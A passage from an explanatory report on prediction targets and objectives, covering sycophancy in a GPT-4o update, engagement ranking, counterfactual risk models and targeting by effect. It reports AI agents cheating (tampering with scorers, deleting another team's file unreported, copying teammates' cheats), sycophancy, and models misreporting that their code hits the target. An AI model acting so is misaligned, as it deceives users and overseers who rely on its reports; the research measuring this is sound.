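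The update generally did well in OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of questions on topics such as maths, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems.

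Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

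OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating false things as fact) can now block a launch, and the company committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence even when A/B test results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

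This is a company's account of its own mistake, written within a week, and it contains no test scores. It also omits how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they usually felt uneasy about something, stopping a release over any doubt would have stopped many good ones. Still, a short delay would have done little harm compared with a public withdrawal, and it would have given OpenAI time to find out what the testers were reacting to.

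### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Social media companies typically rank posts by *engagement*, meaning what users click, share, reply to or linger over. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) based its ranking on predictions of ten kinds of engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what this objective left out.

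The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. For political tweets, they also reported how they felt about the other political side after reading them. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow.

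The algorithm selected tweets that were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the recent tweets, and its selection left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that this kind of ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so a team looking only at usage would have recorded a success. Readers also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, since companies want people to come back.

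The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the collected tweets that person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's existing views. A platform that switched to this objective might reduce one harm and increase another. Many platforms already combine engagement with survey answers rather than relying on either alone.

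The participants came from an online work site, and the audit covers a few weeks of an algorithm that has since changed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. A language model then rated which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For posts the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though a repeat of the study found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

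Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values well, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this explanation is right, changing that one weight would help, and X could still rank posts by engagement. But the evidence is thin. The researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

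### Agents that pass the check and fail the task

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, may cheat to complete a task, which is another reason to look beyond the measured goal. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averaged that share over the scenarios.

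*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Models from the same developer could differ widely. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

"Cheating" here covers several kinds of behaviour. An agent may tamper with the program that scores it, or it may achieve the stated goal but harm something the instructions didn't mention. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared storage system. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A check of free space would have passed, because the other team's work was a payoff that the objective omitted.

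The range from 0.8% to 62.8% is too wide to be chance, so the choice of model matters. Small differences near the top of the ranking are much weaker evidence, since Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1% with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it hard for buyers to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work. The company pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

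Measured cheating rates also depend on how well the tester can spot cheating. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on an automated monitor and treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor may miss cases.

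How often an agent cheats when working alone may not predict how often it cheats in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A company that runs agents in teams should therefore remove a rejected cheat from the shared record, not just reject it.

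### Protecting what people would object to losing

The team should begin by asking each affected group what it would object to losing. People find this easier to answer if they imagine a specific success: "Next June, the number of pupils who fail has halved. What could have happened along the way that would make you regret it?" The team then chooses a measure for each answer and sets a limit on it before the system starts. The district's list might begin like this.

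| Who | What they would object to losing | Separate measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored pupils | Free time, and liking school | Survey each term | Share who like school falls from 80% to 75% |
| Pupils without a place | Teachers' attention | Their attendance and grades | Either falls below last year's range |
| Teachers | Time to prepare lessons | Hours worked | More than two extra hours a week |
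| Parents | A say in their child's timetable | Complaints | Any report of pressure to accept a place |

The district should keep these measures separate from one another and from the system's objective. If it averaged them into one score, a large rise in exam results could hide a fall in everything else. If it trained the system to improve pupil survey results, the system might find ways to improve the answers without improving school, much as GPT-4o learned to please its users.

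When a measure reaches its limit, the team stops pushing the objective further until it knows why. The limit has to allow for chance. If the true share of pupils who like school stays at 80%, a survey of 100 randomly chosen pupils each term would still show 75% or less about 13% of the time, and the district would stop needlessly. With 400 pupils, this would happen less than 1% of the time. If only the 100 tutored pupils matter, the district can survey all of them and repeat the survey a few weeks later before making a permanent change.

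Some losses won't show up in any measure, so one named person should have the authority to block a release on other evidence, such as a tester's unease or a teacher's account of one child. That person should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. A block could last for a fixed period, say two weeks, while the team tries to turn the doubt into a test, so that vague doubts don't delay releases indefinitely. The person should also record every block and every doubt they overruled. After a year or two, the organisation would know how often its testers' doubts proved right, which OpenAI did not report in its account of the GPT-4o update.

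### Why a longer list is still incomplete

One could object that the district has only replaced a short list with a longer one. The theorem applies to any objective that omits even one attribute, however many it includes. Protecting the listed attributes can even worsen the outcome for the omitted ones.

Suppose the district has 12 hours of staff time, with four each for exam coaching, sport and counselling, and values them as before, by adding the square roots of the hours. The total is 6.00. If it doubles coaching to eight hours and takes the time equally from the other two, the total falls to 5.66. If it protects sport but forgets counselling, all four hours come from counselling and the total falls to 4.83, a larger loss than when it protected neither.

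The objection therefore holds for a list used alone, but it is weaker against a list combined with a limit on how far the system may change things. If the district allowed only one extra hour of coaching before a review, the total would fall no lower than 5.97, even if sport had protection and counselling did not. The limit works even if nobody has thought of counselling, and it gives a counsellor time to complain. However, a district that had been neglecting exam coaching would take longer to correct this.

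How tight the limit should be depends on how quickly people would notice a loss and whether they could reverse it. The district can restore an hour of counselling next term. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not undo what people had already done on the new version's advice.

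## Matching the prediction to the decision

Suppose the district has a good measure of learning and has set limits on the side effects of tutoring. It still has to decide which prediction to make from that measure. Some pupils in its past records got tutoring, and the tutoring changed some of their results. This is called *decision dependency*, where past decisions helped produce the outcomes a model learns from.

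Statisticians describe the problem with *potential outcomes*. For each pupil, $Y(0)$ is the result without a tutoring place and $Y(1)$ is the result with one. A result of 1 means a fail and 0 means a pass. The record holds only the result that followed the actual decision, so nobody sees both for the same pupil. A team can aim to predict any of three quantities.

| Quantity | In words | Question it answers |
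|---|---|---|
| $E[Y\mid X]$ | The recorded outcome | How often did pupils like this one fail, given the help such pupils got? |
| $E[Y(0)\mid X]$ | The outcome without action | How often would they fail if none of them got a place? |
| $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X]$ | The effect of acting | How much would a place change their chance of failing? |

Say the district pools several years of records and finds three groups of struggling pupils. Assume for now that, within each group, the tutored pupils were otherwise like the rest.

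| Group | Got tutoring | Failed with tutoring | Failed without | Recorded failures | Failures averted per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40 |
| B | None | Unknown | 45% | 45% | Unknown |
| C | Half | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 5 |

A model trained on all the records will rank group B above group A, because B's failure rate is 45% and A's is 40%. But A's rate is lower only because half of its pupils were tutored. Without tutoring, 60% of A's pupils would fail. A model that predicts the outcome without tutoring will therefore rank A above B. It will also rank C first, although 100 tutoring places in C would avert only 5 failures, compared with 40 in A.

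The size of the distortion follows from the definitions:

$$E[Y(0)\mid X]-E[Y\mid X] = P(D=1\mid X)\times E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X, D=1]$$

The recorded risk is too low by the share of people who got help, multiplied by how much the help lowered their risk. In group A, this gap is 0.5 × 40, or 20 percentage points. If only one pupil in 50 had got tutoring, the gap would be under one point and the district could ignore it.

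Some targets do not have this problem. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish decision-dependent targets from decision-independent ones. For example, the nutritional content of a meal stays the same whatever anyone decides about it, but a pupil's result may depend on the decision made about the pupil.

*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) revisits a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. Both parts of the product were large in this case, because intensive care was common and effective for these patients. Tal adds that doctors may need more than one prediction per patient, such as the outcome with each of two treatments and with no treatment.

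### Learning the risk without action from past records

The usual fix is to train the model only on people who did not get the intervention. It works because, under certain assumptions, their recorded outcomes show what would have happened to everyone else:

$$E[Y(0)\mid X] = E[Y(0)\mid X, D=0] = E[Y\mid X, D=0]$$

The first equality requires *ignorability*, which means that among pupils with the same inputs, who got tutoring is unrelated to how they would have done without it. Ignorability fails if teachers gave places to pupils they knew were in trouble from information missing from the inputs, and we cannot rule that out from the records alone. The second equality holds because an untutored pupil's recorded result is $Y(0)$, provided that one pupil's tutoring does not change another's result.

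The method also needs *overlap*, which means that some pupils of every kind the model will score must have gone without tutoring. Half of group A did, so the model can learn the 60% figure directly. The method could fail for the asthma patients if doctors had sent all of them to intensive care, because dropping the treated patients would leave none with asthma to learn from. The model's predictions for asthma patients would then be extrapolated from patients without asthma, and the hospital would need a doctor's knowledge or some other evidence to correct them.

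A team can estimate the same quantity in two other ways. It can keep all the records, include the tutoring decision as an input, and set that input to "no tutoring" when making predictions. Or it can weight each untutored pupil by one over the chance that a similar pupil went without tutoring, so that in a group where three quarters were tutored, each of the remaining pupils counts four times. Both methods rest on the same assumptions.

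To estimate the *effect* of tutoring, the district needs both tutored and untutored pupils of every kind, and ignorability must hold for results with tutoring too. It has no tutored pupils in group B, so it can't estimate the effect of tutoring for that group from these records, whatever model it uses.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) tried the fix on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child protection hotline, each with over 1,000 features. Staff either "screen in" a call, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, so they need to know the risk a child would face if they screened the call out.

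The county's own tool predicts foster care placement, but that outcome exists only for children whose families have been investigated. This is an example of *selective labels*, and no one can use the outcome to learn what happens without an investigation. Coston and colleagues instead predicted whether someone would report the child again within six months. They trained an ordinary model on all calls and a *counterfactual* model only on calls that staff had screened out.

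Comparing the two was harder than training them, because past decisions had affected the test data as well. A model that correctly says a child would be in danger without help looks wrong if the child got help and was fine. Testing only on screened-out calls avoids this, but those calls are not typical of the rest. Coston and colleagues used a *doubly robust* estimate, which for the average outcome without action is:

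$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i)+\frac{1-D_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat{s}_0(X_i)\big)\right]$$

$\hat{s}_0$ is a model's prediction of the outcome without the intervention, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated probability that a person receives it. The estimate averages the predictions for everyone, then corrects that average using the errors among untreated people, giving more weight to those who were more likely to be treated. It can still be right if one of the two models is wrong, but not if both are. Suppose group A has 200 pupils, 100 of them untutored, and the model wrongly predicts that half would fail without tutoring. Among the untutored pupils, 60 failed where the model predicted 50, an error of 10. Half the group was untutored, so each untutored pupil counts twice. The correction is therefore 20 in 200, which moves the estimate from 50% to the correct 60%. If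 the predictions had been right and $\hat{\pi}$ wrong, the errors would have averaged out to zero and the wrong weights would not have mattered.

The three tests disagreed. The ordinary model looked better on recorded outcomes, the two models looked about the same on screened-out calls, and the counterfactual model looked better on the doubly robust estimate. Coston and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases in which they knew both potential outcomes and the intervention cut the risk by 90%. In the simulation, the test on recorded outcomes favored the wrong model, and the doubly robust test came closest to the truth.

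Nobody knows the truth for the real calls, so the evaluation used what social workers did later. Staff were screening in about half of all calls. At that rate, the ordinary model would have screened in just over half of the children whom workers later placed outside the home, compared with 73% for the counterfactual model. For ranking investigated children by their risk of placement, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62.

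That check assumes the workers placed the right children, and 0.62 is still a weak score. The doubly robust test also relies on ignorability, which Coston and colleagues think is reasonable because the data contain most of the information call screeners use. Even so, it is hard to dismiss the ordinary model's low scores for families that services had helped, since those are the families it is most important for a screening tool to find.

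The same problem can distort a fairness check. In an example from the paper, tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will flag some boys who then pass. Those boys count as false alarms when the model is checked against recorded results, so it seems unfair to boys. Coston and colleagues prove that equal error rates on recorded outcomes imply equal error rates on outcomes without action only under strong conditions. They also found that correcting a model for unequal error rates on recorded outcomes can make the inequality on outcomes without action worse. If the district compares error rates between schools, it should measure them against an estimate of $Y(0)$.

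### Accurate models whose use harms patients

The problems described so far come from decisions people made before the model existed. Once a model is in use, its predictions also change the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can cause harm this way while its accuracy stays the same or even improves.

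Their example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital now treats the patients who gain nothing and turns away those who would have benefited. With some invented figures:

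| Policy | Slow tumours: alive at six months | Fast tumours: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (before) | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours (after) | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, so the hospital withheld treatment from them. As a result, twenty more patients died within six months, and the model's AUC rose because these deaths matched its prediction.

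The opposite happens too. If a model sends help to the people at highest risk and the help works, their outcomes come to resemble everyone else's and the AUC falls. A team that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would end a policy that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when the old policy treated everyone alike and the model divides people into two groups.

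| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Those at highest risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Those at highest risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Those with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration is no safer as a guide. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then using it has changed nobody's outcome. The same forecast matched the outcomes both times, so the outcomes stayed the same. Either no one's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. In the district's case, if the model forecasts that 60% of group A will fail and every pupil in the group then gets tutoring, the forecast ought to look badly wrong by June.

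In real cases, old policies rarely treat everyone or no one, models use more than one feature, and an AUC can also fall because a model works badly on new patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that effective treatment may partly explain the weak results for Epic's first sepsis model. It can't fully explain them, since Epic's second version scored much higher on the same hospital visits. Still, the team's simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme treatment effects.

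They criticise American and European regulators for focusing their guidance on monitoring predictive performance. A hospital should at least record who gets treated and how patients fare, along with the AUC. The best evidence would come from giving the model to a random subset of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

### Whether language models notice the problem

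Analysts increasingly ask a language model to write the prediction code. In Anthropic's trial, 92% of the practitioners picked the outcome measure that their agent was instructed to favour, so it matters whether the agent detects decision dependency that its user has missed.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. They gave each model a data dictionary and ten sample rows, and asked for Python code and an explanation. There were three settings:

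- In child welfare, the right target was the risk of another report if staff screened the call out.
- In healthcare, it was a patient's expected cost without a care-management programme (cost is itself a flawed proxy for need).
- In employment, it was a jobseeker's expected earnings without a training programme.

The prompt had seven versions with different amounts of guidance. Each model answered each version 30 times for every dataset, giving 9,240 responses. Code counted as suitable if it used one of the methods described earlier, such as training only on untreated cases. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses without running the code. In the main sample used to check its scores for the newer models, its judgments about the code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 cases.

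The table gives the share of responses with suitable code, in the order child welfare / healthcare / employment.

| Guidance in the prompt | Six older models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% / 20% | 23% / 2% / 78% |
| Plain description of the setting | 51% / 57% / 51% | 100% / 99% / 99% |
| The same, with the target stated briefly | 56% / 67% / 79% | 99% / 99% / 100% |
| The same, with the target explained | 68% / 72% / 78% | 100% / 99% / 100% |
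| Formal target and the ignorability assumption | 93% / 96% / 99% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Instruction to train on untreated cases | 99% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Formal target, assumption and instruction | 99% / 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Averages hide large differences between the newer models. With no guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code for child welfare 24 times out of 30, Claude Fable 5.1 seven times and GPT-6 Sol three times. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. In employment, Opus and Fable wrote suitable code every time and GPT-6 Astra three times.

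Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% in healthcare and 14% in employment. Of these, 63 of the 86 child-welfare responses warned that the code did not estimate the outcome without intervention, which would have alerted a careful reader, but only 25 of the 60 healthcare responses did. False claims were rarer. Given one of the plain-language prompts, the older models claimed to have hit the target, despite faulty code or a wrong description of it, in 8.1% of responses, compared with 0.15% for the newer models.

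The jump from 23% to 100% is easy to overinterpret, because an analyst who knows to write the "plain description" in the child-welfare prompt has already spotted the problem. That description stated that outcomes might differ between screened-in and screened-out cases because "screening may have protective effects", and that the predictive model could learn from the screening decision but the finished tool must not require it as an input. The prompt without guidance did contain a clue, since the task was to model re-referral "to inform future screening decisions" and the data dictionary listed the services that screened-in families received. But the prompt also literally requested a prediction of the recorded column, and most responses provided one.

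The mistake would also matter more in some settings than in others. In the child-welfare data, about half of the cases were screened in, and investigation cut their average risk from 30% to 10%, so the recorded risk across all cases is roughly 10 points lower than it would have been without investigation. In the healthcare data, about 0.9% of patients were in the programme. If enrolment saved \$5,000 a patient, the average error would be \$45, though it would be larger among the very sick, who are more likely to be enrolled. The 23% score in child welfare is therefore more worrying than the 2% in healthcare, even though the healthcare score is the lowest.

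Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best in employment because its dataset is famous in causal inference research, even though they had altered the data to make it harder to recognise. But 26% of the newer models' healthcare responses mentioned related studies or authors, compared with under 2% of their employment responses, so mentioning the literature was not associated with better code. The best-known study of the healthcare data is about the use of cost as a proxy, and familiarity with that flaw may not help a model find a different one.

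Models can also write correct code without stating the assumptions it depends on. When the prompt only told them to train on untreated cases, 21% of the newer models' responses included any assumption behind the method, as did 2.4% of the older models' suitable responses. Asking a model how confident it is does not help much either. In a follow-up, the older models gave inconsistent answers about the same code in 331 of 1,260 responses. When asked for a percentage, they answered "not applicable", meaning that the code made no attempt to deal with the problem, but when offered categories, they gave a level of confidence.

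Zhang and Coston recommend naming the outcome, the past decision and the inputs available before that decision, then stating the target, the assumptions and the records to train on. They have not tested this advice with working analysts, but following it takes little effort. A reviewer can then check the code before reading the explanation, to see which rows the model trains on. If those rows include both tutored and untutored pupils, with no weights and no adjustment for the decision, the model predicts the recorded outcome, regardless of how the explanation describes the target.

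### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An accurate prediction may still change very little. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 features to score the state's middle school pupils on their chance of graduating on time. Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 of these pupils. The system ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

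To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Pupils whose scores fall just above or below it are nearly alike, but only some of them get the high-risk label and priority for the school's attention. The label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −2 to 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no effect. About 11% of pupils got the label. If the estimate held for all of them, the state's graduation rate would rise by about half a percentage point, which would be a worthwhile gain.

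Part of the reason may be what schools did after seeing the score. The state recommended starting with high-risk pupils, but Liu and colleagues note that it gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act and did not systematically record what help pupils got. Without that record, no one can tell whether the score was useless, the help was ineffective, or pupils got no help. Warning systems elsewhere have done little better. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, in which chronic absence fell slightly after a year and nothing else measurably changed.

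They then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils each model ranked most at risk, 61% of the full model's group and 68% of the school-level model's group graduated on time. Since any help seemed to raise graduation rates by only a few percentage points, they argue, giving it to either group would produce about the same number of extra graduates. Money could also go to whole schools, for smaller classes or better buildings. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told the news site The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach was "much more actionable".

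The argument assumes that help benefits equally everyone who is not already likely to graduate. If help adds five percentage points to every pupil's chance of graduating on time, then helping 1,000 pupils from either list yields 50 more graduates. But suppose it prevents one in eight failures to graduate on time. The full model's list contains about 390 pupils who would not graduate on time and the school-level list about 320, so help would yield 49 more graduates from the first and 40 from the second. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied between subgroups, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. A school-level list also misses struggling pupils in good schools, and the researchers warn against applying the result to places that may differ greatly from Wisconsin socially and geographically, such as New York City. Their broader conclusion, that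 the state could already find the pupils who needed help but lacked help that reliably worked, seems sound.

### Targeting by risk or by effect

An experiment can measure whether help benefits everyone equally. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed trials with over 53,000 students at community colleges of the City University of New York. The colleges sent a random selection of students extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

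The researchers then estimated what would have happened if only half of the students had got reminders, using different rules to choose which half. Because the original assignment was random, they could estimate this from the trial data without running a new trial for each rule.

| Rule for choosing half of the students | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
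| Largest effect, estimated directly from many features | About 68% |
| Largest effect, estimated from the predicted chance of applying | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most, those least likely to apply, worked worse than choosing students at random. The reverse rule, starting with those most likely to apply, did well. A text message can prompt a student who was already close to applying, but it does little for one who has dropped out or doesn't intend to apply.

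The rule in the last row assumes that the reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same amount. If the odds go up by half, a student with a 5% chance rises to about 7%, one with 50% rises to 60%, and one with 95% rises to about 97%, so students in the middle gain most. This simple assumption beat the more flexible method because individual effects are hard to estimate, even with 25,000 students in that year's trial. The team still needed the experiment to find out that the assumption fitted. These were cheap reminders at one university, though, and an intensive tutoring scheme might well help the pupils furthest behind most.

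Other evidence is more favourable to targeting by risk. Sharma and Wilder, in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), found that it tends to beat random allocation, which supports its use by many agencies. Targeting by effect did better still in their analysis, even with some bias in the estimated effects, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. But that result relied partly on simulating a more accurate estimate of effects than they could get in practice. Learning who is at risk is statistically easier than learning who will benefit, and an agency with a new programme has no treated cases to learn from.

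Ranking by risk is also sometimes right. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks whatever the patient's risk, then each patient's benefit is a tenth of their risk, and ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by benefit. So before paying for an experiment, a team should ask the people who deliver the help whether they expect it to work in proportion to need. In the district, they would probably say that pupils like those in group C need something stronger than tutoring.

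Some people may still think the worst-off pupils should come first even if they gain less. Tutoring prevents 5 failures per 100 places in group C and 40 in group A, so choosing C makes sense only to someone who thinks preventing a failure there is worth more than eight times as much as preventing one in group A. The district can't include group B in the comparison until some of its pupils have had tutoring. It could offer a few places there by lottery and see how many of the winners fail.

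## Finding factors the system cannot observe

The methods for estimating how pupils would do without tutoring break down if teachers acted on facts missing from the records, such as the separation of a pupil's parents. An unobserved factor like this, $Z$, can matter in three separate ways:

- It limits accuracy, because the model gives this pupil the same risk as classmates with the same grades and calmer homes.
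- It biases the records, if teachers gave last year's tutoring places to pupils in this kind of trouble.
- It may give the teacher an advantage over the model this year.

The early-screening matrix for missing factors mainly covers the loss of accuracy, so a team needs other checks for the biased records and the teacher's advantage.

### How much missing information limits accuracy

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict children's lives from detailed data about them. The data came from a study that followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child around 2000 and questioned parents, teachers and the children. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams received data up to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. To predict school grades, they had 12,942 features for each child and the grades of 2,121 children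 to learn from.

The best model of grades had an $R^2$ of 0.19 on children it had not seen. An $R^2$ of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average grade for every child, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. Since $\sqrt{1-0.19}=0.9$, the model's typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

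To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), were far above or below the best model's prediction, along with some it had predicted well. The lead interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation. The researchers found three kinds of missing information.

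| What the data lacked | Example | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after age 9 | Charles spent one term of online school in the basement, where he often played video games | 3.15 | 1.75 |
| A fact the survey had not asked about | An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents' address got her into a better one | 3.04 | 3.75 |
| Enough detail | Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest of four options, for a mother who fought with her and sometimes called the police | 2.71 | 1.25 |

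A better survey at age 9 might have helped with Lola and Hennessey, but not with Charles, because he had not yet moved to the basement. Predicting again after such events can take them into account, so the district could rescore its pupils every term.

Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The rarity of important events may explain why. Among pupils with a 30% risk of failing, outcomes have a variance of 0.21. If one in a hundred of these pupils suffers a family crisis, and all of those fail, recording the crisis would raise their predicted risk from 30% to 100%, but the average squared error for the whole group would fall only from 0.21 to about 0.205. If a different rare event matters for each child, a team would have to record a great many events to improve the predictions much.

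Each new feature also gives the model more to learn. With 1,000 features, a linear model that allows for interactions between pairs has 500,500 quantities to estimate, but the Challenge had data on only 2,121 children. New features can therefore reduce the error due to missing information while increasing the error due to poor learning, and total error may rise.

The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of factors the data leave out than of how much each one matters. A sympathetic listener can find a plausible turning point in almost any childhood, and nobody could check whether Charles would have got good grades upstairs. The researchers also deliberately chose extreme cases. The best team reached 0.19 with about two thousand examples, so that figure is not a ceiling.

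Yan and Rahal object to calling the remaining error irreducible, arguing that nobody can know how much of it is truly random. They add that the wording of the target matters, since it is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when. Their warning also applies to *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, which tried to predict how long individuals live. Its best model had an $R^2$ of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. But the inputs were core social and demographic facts, so we can infer little from this result about how well medical records could predict lifespan.

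The district has an easier task than the Challenge teams had. The interview study's working paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, suggests that predictions may be more accurate over very short periods, or when past values of the outcome are a good guide to future ones. The district is predicting months ahead, not six years, and last year's grades are close to what it wants to predict. It should measure its own accuracy rather than assume its predictions will be as poor as the Challenge's.

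### How hidden reasons for past decisions distort the records

An unobserved factor causes a different problem when past decision-makers acted on it. Bail is the clearest example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only released defendants can fail to appear in court, so the records show this outcome only for them, a problem called selective labels. The judge may also notice things that aren't in the file, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If these affect both the decision and the risk, released defendants differ in risk from jailed defendants with identical files.

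*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on the released defendants estimates the risk of people whom a human had already chosen to release, $P(Y\mid X, D=1)$, but the court needs the risk of everyone who comes before it, $P(Y\mid X)$. Ordinary testing has the same problem, because the test cases are released defendants too.

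*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares judges with a model despite the missing outcomes. It uses records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained their model to predict failures to appear. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

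That alone does not prove the judges wrong, since a lenient judge might knowingly accept high risks. The researchers therefore used the differences between judges. Which judge hears a case depends on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The comparison works like this:

1. Sort the judges into five groups, from most to least lenient.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient group released. Their outcomes are all known.
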